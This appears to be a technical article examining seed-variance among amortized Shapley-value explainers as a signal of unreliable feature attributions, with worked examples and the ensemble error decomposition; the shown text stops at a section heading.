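# Disagreement between explainers trained with different random seeds as a measure of uncertainty in feature attributions

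## What is a learned explainer, and how can it be wrong?

A learned explainer is a model that predicts how much each part of an input contributed to another model's output. It does this in one pass, while older methods run the model being explained hundreds or thousands of times. On some inputs, though, the explainer is badly wrong, and nothing in its output shows it. One proposed check is to train the explainer several times, changing only the random seed, and measure how much the copies disagree about each input. Large disagreement would then mark an explanation as one to distrust. Whether this check works depends on what the explainer is supposed to reproduce and how it learns to do so.

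### Feature attributions and Shapley values

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one per input feature, giving each feature's contribution to one output of a model. Attributions are easiest to work out for a linear model. Suppose a lender scores applicants as 5 + 2 × income − 3 × debts, with income and debts in convenient units. An applicant with an income of 4 and debts of 1 scores 10. The natural attribution is +8 for income and −3 for debts, with the constant 5 assigned to neither feature.

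The +8 comes from comparing the applicant with someone who has no income, and a comparison with the average applicant would give a different number. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give an example where this choice matters a good deal. A linear model takes height, weight and gender, and an "absent" feature counts as zero. If the code for male is 0, being male gets an attribution of 0. If male is instead coded as 1, and the model is adjusted so that every output stays the same, being male gets −10.

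A neural network has no such coefficients to read off, and its features interact. For example, a classifier might estimate the probability that a restaurant review is positive. For the review "not amazing", it might output 0.5 with both words blanked out, 0.9 for "amazing" alone, 0.4 for "not" alone and 0.1 for both words together (these numbers are invented). Adding "not" lowers the output by 0.1 if it is added first and by 0.8 if it is added after "amazing". The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the people who produced it, averages each word's effect over the possible orders. This gives −0.45 for "not" and +0.05 for "amazing", which add up to the total change from 0.5 to 0.1.

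For *d* features the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *D* is the set of all features, *S* runs over the subsets that leave out feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output of the explained model (the fixed model being explained) when only the features in *S* are present. The term in brackets is the change in output when feature *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

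The rule is appealing because it is the only additive attribution with three properties, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the name SHAP. The attributions add up to the output, a feature missing from the input gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

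The formula takes a lot of computation because it needs *v* for every subset, and *d* features have 2^*d* subsets. The two-word review took four runs of the classifier. Ten features take 1,024 runs, twenty take about a million, and a review of 100 words would take around 10^30. These counts assume one fixed replacement for each absent feature, and averaging over several replacements multiplies them. Linear models and decision trees allow shortcuts. For an arbitrary neural network, the usual approach is to estimate the values from a sample of subsets, as *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) explains.

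### Monte Carlo explanations

A Monte Carlo explanation estimates Shapley values from the explained model's outputs on a random sample of altered inputs.

Permutation sampling follows the averaging idea directly. Draw a random ordering of the features, start with all of them absent, put them back one at a time, and record how much the output moves at each step. Repeat for *m* orderings and average the movements for each feature. The cost is *md* + 1 runs, so twelve orderings of a 100-token review take 1,201. (A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which language models read text.)

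KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, goes by way of regression. Write each sampled subset as a row of ones and zeros for present and absent features, run the explained model on it, and fit a linear model that predicts the output from the row. If subset *S* has weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

then the coefficients of the regression over all subsets are exactly the Shapley values, and a sample of subsets gives an estimate. The weights are largest for subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full. Every run helps to estimate every feature at once. Covert and Lee found in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) that the error of the method is nearly all variance, with virtually no bias, so more samples do bring it closer to the right answer.

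Sampling-based explanations may need a great many samples to become stable. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) ran KernelSHAP repeatedly on the same Yelp restaurant reviews, changing only which altered inputs the sampler drew. It compared the resulting token rankings by Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation between two runs was only 0.16 with 200 samples per review, 0.37 with 2,000 and 0.63 with 8,000. At 8,000 samples, one explanation took about two minutes on an A100 GPU. Permutation sampling with 25 orderings was more stable, with a correlation of 0.84, and took three minutes.

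### Amortized explainers

An amortized explainer moves this computation to the training stage. Researchers compute Monte Carlo explanations for a few thousand inputs and train a model to predict them from the input. The trained model then produces each new explanation in a single pass. The hope is that similar inputs have similar explanations. In sentiment classification, for example, the same emotional words matter in many reviews.

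The training loss is ordinary squared error:

$$\min_f \sum_{(x,y)} \bigl\lVert f(x,y) - \mathrm{MC}^n(x,y) \bigr\rVert^2$$

where *x* is an input, *y* the output to explain, *f* the explainer and MC^*n* a Monte Carlo explanation that used *n* runs of the explained model. What the explainer is really after is the target explanation, the costly attribution that the Monte Carlo labels only estimate, usually the Shapley values themselves. Training on rough labels sounds like a recipe for rough predictions, but a squared-error fit aims at the average label for inputs of a given sort, and sampling noise tends to cancel in an average. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Amortization*, showed that noise in the labels slows training without changing the function it heads towards, although biased labels teach the wrong function. In their test on photographs cut into 196 patches, an explainer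 that learned from KernelSHAP labels of 512 samples each came closer to the target than its own labels did.

Two explainer designs recur in work on seed disagreement. For tabular data, the explainer is a small multilayer perceptron, a type of neural network, that takes a row and outputs one number per column. For text, it is a linear layer applied to token embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent each token in its context. The attribution of token *j* with embedding *e_j* is *We_j* + *b*. *W* and *b* are the same for every token of every text, so the explainer gets information about context only through the embedding.

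Yang and colleagues, who proposed the text design, put the layer on top of the language model BERT. Their explainer took under 50 milliseconds per review. On Yelp, its rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with the reference, which was permutation sampling with 25 orderings. KernelSHAP reached 0.51 with 2,000 samples and 0.70 with 8,000. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the explainer's correlation was only 0.42.

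*OperatorSHAP* (2026) extends this approach to neural operators, networks whose input is a whole function. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) uses amortized explainers in a fraud-review system that has to respond within milliseconds, though these explainers learn directly from the KernelSHAP regression and need no precomputed labels.

### A bad explanation behind an average

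A correlation of 0.61 is an average over a test set, so it doesn't show which reviews were explained badly. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024), which proposed seed disagreement as a warning sign for amortized explainers, opens with a badly explained review of a pizza place. The reviewer found the crust crispy but bland and the cheese "not amazing", but still thought the place was better than any national chain. The classifier called the review negative, and the target explanation includes "not amazing" among the phrases responsible. The amortized explainer missed that phrase and, according to the paper's preprint, also got "Better than" wrong. The mean squared error against the target was 0.31, and combining the amortized explanation with a Monte Carlo estimate reduced it to 0.07.

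It is unclear why the explainer missed the phrase. Yang and colleagues suggest that amortized explainers overlook rare tokens, but "amazing" is common in restaurant reviews. The negation may be the cause, though this is a guess. The faulty explanation looked like any other, so a user who relied on it to learn why the classifier labeled this review negative would have missed one of the main reasons.

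There were other cases like it. Among the 5% of Yelp reviews with the worst explanations, the fast rankings correlated negatively with the target, so they tended to rank important tokens low and unimportant ones high. The average correlation in these experiments was modest, at around 0.2, well below what Yang and colleagues reported with a different reference.

### What "accurate" means

All these figures measure distance from the target explanation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explicitly define a high-quality explanation as one that is close to the target, and they rely on earlier user studies for evidence that the target itself is useful. An "accurate" explanation is therefore one that closely matches the target, and there are reasons to be careful with the term.

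The target against which a fast explainer is measured can itself be noisy. On the text datasets, Monteiro Paes and colleagues could not compute exact Shapley values, so they used KernelSHAP with a little over 8,000 model runs per text as the target. At about that setting, and with the same Yelp classifier, Yang and colleagues found an agreement of only 0.63 between two KernelSHAP runs. Some of the measured error of a fast explainer on text is therefore probably error in the target. The result also depends on the distance used. Yang and colleagues found pairs of explanations with a squared error as low as 0.01 that still ordered the tokens differently, so squared error and rank correlation can disagree.

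The target itself may also be a poor one to copy. The recoded gender example shows that a Shapley value depends on what replaces an absent feature, and other attribution methods rest on other choices. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys attribution methods and concludes that none is free of assumptions. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

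An explainer can approximate its target well without being useful to people. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, who saw explanations built on eight versions of the Shapley value. No version made the participants' decisions more accurate, but the explanations made the participants more confident. Poor approximation cannot explain this result, because the amortized explainers matched their targets well. This is a serious problem for Shapley explanations in that setting. Checking the explainer cannot resolve this problem, because the check only concerns the distance between the fast explanation and its target.

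### Seeds, ensembles and two kinds of uncertainty

A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Repeating the training with the same seed produces the same model, barring differences caused by hardware, but changing the seed produces a slightly different one. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of language models varied almost as much when only the initial weights or only the data order changed as when both did.

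An ensemble is a set of models, called members, that perform the same task and whose outputs are compared or averaged. Here, the members are amortized explainers trained with different random seeds. Only the explainer is retrained, while the explained model stays fixed, so all members have the same target for any given input. Yang and colleagues retrained their text explainer this way on identical data, and the rankings from different runs correlated at 0.76 on Yelp. They took this as a sign of stability. It does indicate stability on average, but the members could still disagree on particular reviews.

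Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) is the standard introduction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the quantity itself, as with the result of the next coin toss, and more data does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair, and more data or computation could reduce it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the second definition and argues that some ignorance remains after any amount of data from the usual source and can be removed only with data from a different one.

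## How is the disagreement computed for one input?

The disagreement score requires several copies of the amortized explainer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues ran the training 20 times for each dataset, with a different random seed each time. Each copy then explains the new input, so every feature has 20 attributions instead of one. The score is the variance of these attributions, averaged over the features. With *k* copies and *d* features, the formula is

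$$s(x) = \frac{1}{dk} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathrm{Amor}^1(x)_i, \ldots, \mathrm{Amor}^k(x)_i\bigr)$$

where Amor^*j*(*x*)_*i* is copy *j*'s attribution for feature *i*. The paper calls the score "deep uncertainty", after deep ensembles, an older method that trains several neural networks to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. Seed variance is a more descriptive name. The calculation doesn't involve the target explanation, so it works for inputs where nobody has computed one. The user still receives the attribution of a single explainer.

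The formula divides by both *d* and *k*, although the paper describes the score as a plain average of the variances, which means dividing only by *d*. Dividing by *k* as well would make sense if the user received the average of all the explanations, because an average of *k* independent values has 1/*k* of the variance of one value. The extra factor is the same for every input, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it does change the scale, so a cutoff chosen with five explainers won't be valid with twenty.

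### An example with four explainers

Suppose four explainers produce these attributions for two inputs with three features each (the numbers are invented):

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer 1 | 0.50, −0.20, 0.10 | 0.60, −0.10, 0 |
| Explainer 2 | 0.52, −0.18, 0.08 | 0.20, 0.30, 0 |
| Explainer 3 | 0.48, −0.22, 0.12 | 0.50, 0, 0 |
| Explainer 4 | 0.50, −0.20, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.20, 0 |

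For the first feature of input A, the mean is 0.50 and the deviations from it are 0, 0.02, −0.02 and 0. The squared deviations sum to 0.0008, and dividing by four gives a variance of 0.0002. The other two features have the same variance, so the average of the three variances is also 0.0002.

For input B, the first feature has a mean of 0.40 and deviations of 0.2, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.1, which gives a variance of 0.025. The second feature has the same variance, and the third has zero variance. The average across the three features is 0.0167, about 83 times the average for A. The published formula divides each average by *k* again, which gives 0.00005 for A and 0.0042 for B and leaves the ratio unchanged.

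Square roots are easier to interpret because they are in the same units as the attributions. They are 0.014 for A and 0.13 for B, so the typical disagreement about a feature of B is larger than the second feature's average attribution of 0.10.

### What one number hides

The explainers agree about input B more than its score suggests. They all give the third feature zero and have a total of 0.5, and they differ only in how they split that total between the first two features. For input A, the totals vary a little, from 0.38 to 0.42. Agreement on the total isn't very useful, though, because the user wants to know the split. As in the two-word review, Shapley values add up to the total change in output, which can be found with two runs of the explained model.

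The variance of each feature shows where the explainers disagree. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026), which works with ensembles of the explained model, computes the covariance matrix of the members' attributions and reports its diagonal, the list of per-feature variances. For input B these variances are 0.025, 0.025 and 0, so the explainers agree on the third feature. The covariance between the first two features, which is off the diagonal, is −0.025. It is negative because explainers that give more to the first feature give correspondingly less to the second. Seed variance is the average of the diagonal entries and does not include the covariances.

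Averaging over features also dilutes a disagreement that is limited to a few of them. If input B had 97 more features on which all four explainers agreed exactly, its score would fall from 0.0167 to 0.0005, only 2.5 times that of A. Disagreement over "not amazing" in a long restaurant review could be hidden this way. The mean squared error that Monteiro Paes and colleagues use to judge explanations also averages over features, so dilution may do little to weaken the match between score and error, but it matters more to a user who cares about that one phrase.

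The score also depends on the size of the attributions. Multiplying all of A's attributions by ten would raise its variance to 0.02, above that of B, even though the explainers would still agree on every sign and on the order of the features. This problem is probably milder for Shapley values than for some alternatives. Covert and colleagues found that for LIME and Banzhaf values, two related kinds of attribution, most inputs had small attributions and a few had very large ones, which dominated the squared error. However, *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods* (2023) compared four attribution methods on two datasets and found no strong correlation between a feature's attribution and its uncertainty. It also found some inputs with almost no uncertainty, like input A.

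Measures based on signs or ranks avoid the problem of scale. Four explainers form six pairs, and each pair either agrees or disagrees about whether a feature's attribution is positive, negative or zero. For ranks, one can average the Spearman correlation over the pairs.

| Measure | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each feature | 0.0002, 0.0002, 0.0002 | 0.025, 0.025, 0 |
| Pairs that agree on each feature's sign | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 1, 6 |
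| Average Spearman correlation, ranking by absolute size | 1 | 0.62 |
| Average Spearman correlation, ranking by signed value | 1 | 0.37 |

Sign agreement measures whether the explainers agree on the direction of a feature's effect, which variance does not. The explainers disagree on whether B's second feature raised or lowered the output, yet attributions of 1.0, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7, which are all positive, would have the same variance. But sign agreement treats 0.001 and −0.001 as a full disagreement, and ranks are just as sensitive to tiny differences when two features are nearly tied. The result for ranks also depends on whether one sorts by absolute size or by signed value, as the last two rows show.

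Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) show in *Partial Order in Chaos* that variance and rank agreement can both mislead. They trained five neural networks on an artificial problem with four features, two of which were equally important by design, and computed Shapley values for one input. (They retrained the model being explained rather than the explainer, but the arithmetic is the same.) The two important features had the highest variances, 0.46 and 0.34, compared with 0.10 and 0.12 for the others. Yet all five networks ranked them above the other two, so variance made the explanation look less certain than it was. Rank agreement made the order of the two important features look more certain than it was. It was 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1 because only one network ordered them differently, but that network was the second most accurate of the five.

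Laberge and colleagues therefore keep only the statements on which all sufficiently accurate models agree. For input B, this rule would keep the statements that the first feature contributes positively, the third contributes nothing and the total is 0.5. It would leave open the sign of the second feature's contribution and which of the first two contributions is larger. This is more useful to someone reading the explanation than the number 0.0167, but a single number per input is convenient for choosing which of ten thousand explanations to recompute.

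### What the seed changes

A seed controls the initial weights and the data order, and it can also control dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. If the same script produces the Monte Carlo explanations used as training labels, the seed can change the feature orderings used to compute them.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues do not say which of these varied, only that they ran the "training pipeline" 20 times. They describe a single training dataset of Monte Carlo explanations, which suggests all 20 copies learned from the same labels, but only the released code can confirm this. This matters because copies trained on the same noisy labels can learn the same mistakes, and those mistakes will not show up as disagreement.

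For neural networks, the choice among the other sources of randomness may matter little. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier 100 times for each source they varied: the initial weights, the data order, the random alterations of the training images, or the tiny differences in low-level GPU operations that no seed controls. In every case, two copies disagreed on between 10.5% and 10.7% of the test images. Changing one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent had roughly the same effect on the spread in accuracy, because training amplifies small differences. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that varying either the initial weights or the data order gave most of the benefit of an ensemble.

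*The FID Lottery* (2026) found larger differences between the sources of randomness when training generative models. The standard deviation of a quality score was 0.44 when everything varied, 0.29 when only the initial weights did and 0.22 when only the data order did. An ensemble that varied only the initial weights would have missed about a third of the spread.

A seed may also control less than researchers expect. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed set the initial weights and dropout but was not passed to the code that shuffled the data, so all three runs used the examples in the same order. Covert and colleagues started their image explainers from a pretrained classifier, so only the added output layers were initialized at random.

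Disagreement among the text explainers is harder to account for, because they are linear regressions on token embeddings. Fitting a linear model by squared error has no separate local minima for different runs to end up in. Summers and Dinneen found that linear models whose starting weights differed by one bit stayed close together throughout training. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained on 2,000 texts per dataset. At around a hundred tokens each, that would give about 200,000 tokens for fitting a single linear layer, which is probably enough to make the best fit nearly unique. If the embeddings and labels were fixed and training ran to completion, the 20 copies should have been almost identical.

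The copies must have differed at least slightly, since their disagreement correlated with error on the text datasets. Perhaps training stopped before the weights had settled, in which case the score reflects unfinished optimization, or perhaps each copy had its own labels, and the score reflects noise in the Monte Carlo explanations. The paper does not give enough detail to tell which.

### How many explainers

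A variance estimated from a handful of values is imprecise. If a feature's attributions follow a normal distribution across seeds, the standard error of the estimate, relative to the true variance, is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k-1}}$$

The error is 71% for five explainers, 47% for ten and 32% for twenty. Reducing it to 10% would take about 200 explainers. Averaging over many features reduces the error if the features vary independently, but they often don't. In input B, the first two features mirror each other, so the second adds no information.

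Ranking inputs by variance takes less precision than measuring the variances themselves. The variances of inputs A and B are so far apart that four explainers would almost always rank them correctly. Inputs with closer variances are harder to rank. If one input's true variance is twice another's, each input has a single feature, and the two estimates are independent, five explainers would reverse the order 26% of the time and twenty would do so about 7% of the time.

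These figures assume a normal distribution, but training sometimes fails badly. In *The FID Lottery*, runs that differed only in data order mostly gave nearly identical results, with an occasional bad one. A single bad explainer among five could dominate the score for many inputs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues report results only for *k* = 20, so their experiments don't show how much worse a smaller ensemble would perform.

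### Setting the threshold

There is no natural cutoff for the score. Laberge and colleagues make this complaint about variance in general: it is unclear how low it has to be before one can trust an attribution. Monteiro Paes and colleagues get around this by having the user choose the coverage, the fraction of inputs whose fast explanation the user will accept without further computation. They then compute the score for every input in a calibration set, which they keep separate from the training data, and set the threshold at the matching quantile:

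$$t_\alpha = \min\{\,t : \Pr\nolimits_{\text{cal}}[s(x) \le t] \ge \alpha\,\}$$

Here α is the coverage and Pr_cal is the proportion of the calibration set. The calibration sets had 1,000 inputs, so the threshold for 80% coverage is the 800th smallest score. A new input with a score at or below the threshold keeps its fast explanation, and one with a higher score gets further computation. For example, with a threshold of 0.001, input A would keep its fast explanation and input B would get further computation.

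A user with limited compute can choose the coverage α based on how many runs of the explained model they can make per input on average. An accepted explanation takes one run and a flagged one takes *n* + 1, where *n* is the number of runs for a Monte Carlo explanation. The average is therefore 1 + (1 − α)*n*. Twelve orderings of a 100-token review take *n* = 1,201 runs, so a coverage of 80% means about 241 runs per review on average.

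Coverage on new inputs will differ slightly from the target because the calibration set is a sample. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a target of 80%, the typical deviation is about 1.3 percentage points. The deviation can be much larger if the new inputs come from a different source.

Choosing the coverage does not limit the error. At 80% coverage, the rule flags about one explanation in five and accepts the rest, however good or poor they are. To find a threshold that keeps the average error below a chosen level, a user would also need target explanations for the calibration inputs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues needed 20 hours on an A100 GPU to compute these for the 4,000 Yelp reviews in their experiments.

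## Why should disagreement go with error?

Variance across seeds is computed without the target explanation, so its connection to error isn't obvious. Part of the connection is arithmetic, because the explainers' average squared error equals their variance plus their shared error, which is the squared distance between their average attribution and the target. Disagreement doesn't measure shared error, so its usefulness as an uncertainty score depends on how shared error varies from one input to the next.

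### The error identity

Let *a_j* be member *j*'s attributions for one input, *ā* the average over all *k* members, and *t* the target explanation. Each member's error is its deviation from the average plus the error of the average:

$$a_j - t = (a_j - \bar a) + (\bar a - t)$$

Squaring this gives two squared terms and a cross term, 2(*a_j* − *ā*)·(*ā* − *t*). The factor *ā* − *t* is the same for every member, and the deviations *a_j* − *ā* add up to zero, so the cross term vanishes in the average over members. This leaves

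$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert a_j - t\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar a - t\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert a_j - \bar a\rVert^2$$

The left side is the members' average squared error. The right side is the squared shared error plus the members' variance, summed over the features. Dividing both sides by the number of features turns the variance term into seed variance, without the extra factor of *k* in the published formula.

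Krogh and Vedelsby published this identity in 1994 as the ambiguity decomposition. *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) proves it for weighted averages too. Rieger and Hansen applied it to explanations in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability* (2019), although they combined different explanation methods rather than copies of one explainer. The identity holds exactly for every input, however the ensemble members were trained. It also holds if the target is a noisy estimate, but the noise then becomes part of the shared error.

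The identity relating disagreement to error requires squared error, as Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*. Suppose two members of an ensemble give a feature 0.1 and 0.3. If the target is 0.2, their average absolute error is 0.1 and the error of their average is 0, a gap of 0.1. If the target is 0, both errors are 0.2, so the gap is 0, even though the members disagree by the same amount. With squared error, the gap is 0.01 for both targets. Rank correlation has no such identity either.

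The variance formula also has to divide by *k*. Some software divides by *k* − 1, which would raise input B's summed variance from 0.05 to 0.067. With 20 members, the difference is only 5%.

### Inputs A and B again

The four explainers in the earlier example agreed closely about input A and disagreed about input B. With invented targets for both inputs, the errors are as follows, summed over the three features:

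| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Average attribution | 0.50, −0.20, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.10, 0 |
| Target explanation | 0.10, 0.30, 0 | 0.40, 0.10, 0 |
| Squared error of each explainer | 0.4200, 0.4132, 0.4292, 0.4200 | 0.08, 0.08, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Average squared error | 0.4206 | 0.05 |
| Squared shared error | 0.42 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.0006 | 0.05 |

For B, the average attribution is exactly right, so all the error is variance. For A, nearly all the error is shared. The explainers wrongly agree that the first feature matters most and that the second lowers the output. A's average error is more than eight times B's, but B's seed variance is about 83 times A's. A threshold between the two variances would accept the worse explanation and flag the better one.

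The identity therefore makes seed variance a lower bound on the members' average error. A high score means the average error is high, but the average error can also be high when the score is low. The published score is divided by an extra factor of *k*, so the bound is *k* times that score, or 20 times in the experiments of Monteiro Paes and colleagues. An individual member's error can be below the bound, which applies only to the average. Two of B's explainers, for example, have an error of 0.02, while the variance is 0.05.

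Variance can rank inputs correctly by average error even when the shared error isn't zero. The input with the higher variance also has the higher average error unless the other input's shared error is larger by more than the difference in variance. That difference is 0.0494 for A and B, so if B's average is exactly right, A's average can be up to 0.22 away from its target before the ranking becomes wrong. In the table, A's average is 0.65 away.

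Over a whole set of inputs, write *V* for the variance and *S* for the squared shared error. The covariance between the score and the average error is then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(V,\, S+V) = \mathrm{Var}(V) + \mathrm{Cov}(V, S)$$

where Var and Cov are taken across inputs. This is positive even if shared error has nothing to do with disagreement, because *V* is part of the error it is supposed to predict. If *S* and *V* are uncorrelated and *S* has three times the spread of *V* (measured as variance across inputs), the correlation between score and error is still 0.5. A positive correlation is therefore weak evidence that disagreement can detect shared error. A better test would compare the variance with the error of the members' average, which doesn't contain *V* as a term.

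### One explainer or the average of all

The meaning of the variance depends on which explanation the user receives. If the user receives the output of one randomly chosen member, the expected squared error is *S* + *V*, so the variance is part of that error. This case applies to the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, which delivers the output of a single explainer.

A user who receives the average of the members has an error of *S* alone. Averaging reduces the expected error from 0.05 to zero for input B, but only from 0.4206 to 0.42 for input A. The variance is the error that averaging removed, so a high score marks an input where averaging helped a lot. Such an input may still have a poor explanation, but only if shared error tends to be high where variance is high.

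*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) makes the same point about ensembles in general. The disagreement term counts as epistemic variance if the choice of member is unresolved, and as beneficial diversity if the members are combined.

Averaging a finite number of members doesn't completely remove the effect of the seeds. With 20 members, about 5% of the seed variance remains in the expected error of the average. This remainder is part of *S*, so disagreement has a small built-in correlation even with the average's error.

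Rieger and Hansen's experiments suggest that averaging can help in practice. For each of five image classifiers, they averaged the heatmaps from five explanation methods. They scored each heatmap by how quickly the classifier's output fell as they removed the image regions the heatmap ranked highest. The average beat the best single method on four classifiers (81.1 to 77.8 on ResNet101, for example) and tied on the fifth. Different methods probably disagree more than different seeds do, so averaging over seeds may bring a smaller gain.

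### Disagreement from noisy labels

The identity doesn't explain why members disagree more about some inputs than others. The simplest case is a linear explainer fitted by least squares, with new random noise in the labels for each fit.

Let each row of a matrix *X* be one training input, such as a token embedding, and let *x* be a new input. Suppose the target really is a linear function of the input, and each training label is the target plus independent noise of variance *s*². The fitted weights are (*X*′*X*)⁻¹*X*′*y*, where *y* is the list of labels and the prime denotes a transpose. If one repeats the fit with new noise, the prediction for *x* has variance

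$$s^2\, x'(X'X)^{-1}x$$

This variance is large if *x* points in a direction that is rare in the training data. For example, suppose an embedding has two coordinates and there are 100 training tokens, 90 with embedding (1, 0) and 10 with embedding (0, 1). *X*′*X* is then a diagonal matrix with entries 90 and 10. The variance is *s*²/90 for a common token and *s*²/10 for a rare one, nine times as much. For an embedding of (0, 3), three times as long as those of the rare training tokens, it is 0.9*s*².

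In this setting, disagreement is an ideal sign of error because the fits are right on average, which makes their variance equal to their expected squared error. But the formula for the variance depends only on the inputs and the noise level. If the target were not linear, every fit would share the resulting error and the variance would not change. The score would then measure how unfamiliar an input is, which is related to how hard it is to explain but not identical to it.

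In real Monte Carlo labels, the noise can differ between tokens, and the errors within one text are not independent because its labels come from the same random orderings. This would change the exact formula, but rare directions would still tend to have more variance unless their labels were much less noisy.

### When a linear explainer has no seed variance

If the labels are fixed and the training inputs cover every direction, so that *X*′*X* has an inverse, a linear explainer has a single best fit. Fully trained copies all reach that fit, so seed variance is zero for every input, including unfamiliar ones, but noise in the labels still causes error.

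Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, describe the general pattern. They divide the variance of a trained model into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{D,\gamma} = \mathbb{E}_D[\mathrm{Var}_\gamma] + \mathrm{Var}_D(\mathbb{E}_\gamma)$$

Here *D* is the training data, including its labels, and γ is the random choices in training. An ensemble that varies only the seed estimates the variance over γ for one data set, but not the variation between data sets. For the fully trained linear explainer, the variance due to the seed is zero, and the least-squares formula gives the variance between data sets. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating such uncertainty estimates as lower bounds.

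The linear text explainers of Monteiro Paes and colleagues did disagree, perhaps because each run drew new labels or because training stopped early. The effect of either cause on the score is inferred from the mathematics. With new labels, the least-squares formula would roughly apply, and the score would be highest for unfamiliar tokens.

Unfinished training would have a similar effect. In the example with 90 common tokens and 10 rare ones, suppose two copies start with different weights and are trained by ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. Each step shrinks the difference between their weights by 9% in the common direction and by 1% in the rare one. After 100 steps, 0.008% of the original difference remains in the common direction and 37% in the rare one. The copies would then disagree mostly about rare tokens, even if they were trained on identical labels.

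A theorem from Covert and colleagues also suggests that rare directions slow training. For a linear explainer trained on random examples with a shrinking step size, they prove that the expected excess loss after *T* steps is at most a constant divided by *T* + 1. The constant is large if some direction is rare in the training data.

Unfinished training is plausible here because Yang and colleagues, whose design Monteiro Paes and colleagues followed, trained for at most ten passes through the data and stopped early based on performance on a validation set. However, the two explainers may differ. Yang and colleagues list dropout among their sources of randomness, and if they also updated the BERT model underneath the linear layer, their explainer was a neural network and the argument about a single best fit doesn't apply to it. We therefore can't infer from their correlation of 0.76 between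 runs how much purely linear explainers would disagree.

If the text explainers were in fact linear, there may be a way to get the same score with less computation. The variance of a linear explainer's attribution for a token with embedding *e* is *e*′*Ce*, where *C* is the covariance matrix of the weights across seeds (with a constant 1 added to *e* to account for the bias), so the score needs only *C* from the ensemble. With redrawn labels and even noise, *C* is *s*²(*X*′*X*)⁻¹, which can be computed from the training embeddings, up to the constant *s*², without training any explainers. Comparing the result with the score from 20 explainers would show whether the ensemble adds anything beyond a measure of unfamiliarity.

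### Neural networks

The tabular explainers are neural networks, which can disagree even when the labels are fixed and training is complete. Their loss generally has many low points, and different seeds can lead to different ones. The resulting networks may fit the training data equally well but give different outputs on other inputs.

A very small example has one input and one attribution. The training inputs are 0 and 1, with labels 0 and 1. Two networks built from the standard unit max(0, ·) fit both labels exactly:

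$$f_1(x) = \max(0, x), \qquad f_2(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1)$$

For *x* between 0 and 1, the networks give the same output. Beyond 1, *f*₁ keeps rising while *f*₂ stays at 1, so at *x* = 2 their outputs are 2 and 1. The training data don't determine the answer there, and at most one of the two outputs can be right.

Suppose the target is *x*². At *x* = 0.5 the target is 0.25 and both networks output 0.5, so the variance is zero and the squared error is 0.0625. At *x* = 2 the target is 4. The variance is 0.25 and the squared shared error is 6.25, so the average squared error is their sum, 6.5. The variance is 4% of the average squared error at *x* = 2, but it still ranks the two inputs correctly, because shared error is also larger away from the training data.

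Networks tend to disagree where the data constrain them poorly, and their average is also less likely to be close to the target there. This is the main reason to hope that disagreement tracks the error of the average as well as its own share of the error. The tendency can fail, however. If the target varied sharply between 0 and 1 but was 1.5 at *x* = 2, the networks could agree between 0 and 1 and be badly wrong, yet disagree at *x* = 2, where their average was exactly right.

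Tolloso, Bacciu and Bonati (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, found a similar gap between how well an uncertainty estimate ranks errors and how well it measures their size. They trained ensembles of ten neural networks to predict the energies of molecules, and estimated uncertainty by adding the members' disagreement to a noise level that each member had learned to predict. On molecular configurations with higher energies than any in the training range for the same molecule, this estimate ranked the errors better than on familiar ones. But it underestimated their size much more, with a calibration error four to seven times as large.

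## Does disagreement pick out the poor explanations in experiments?

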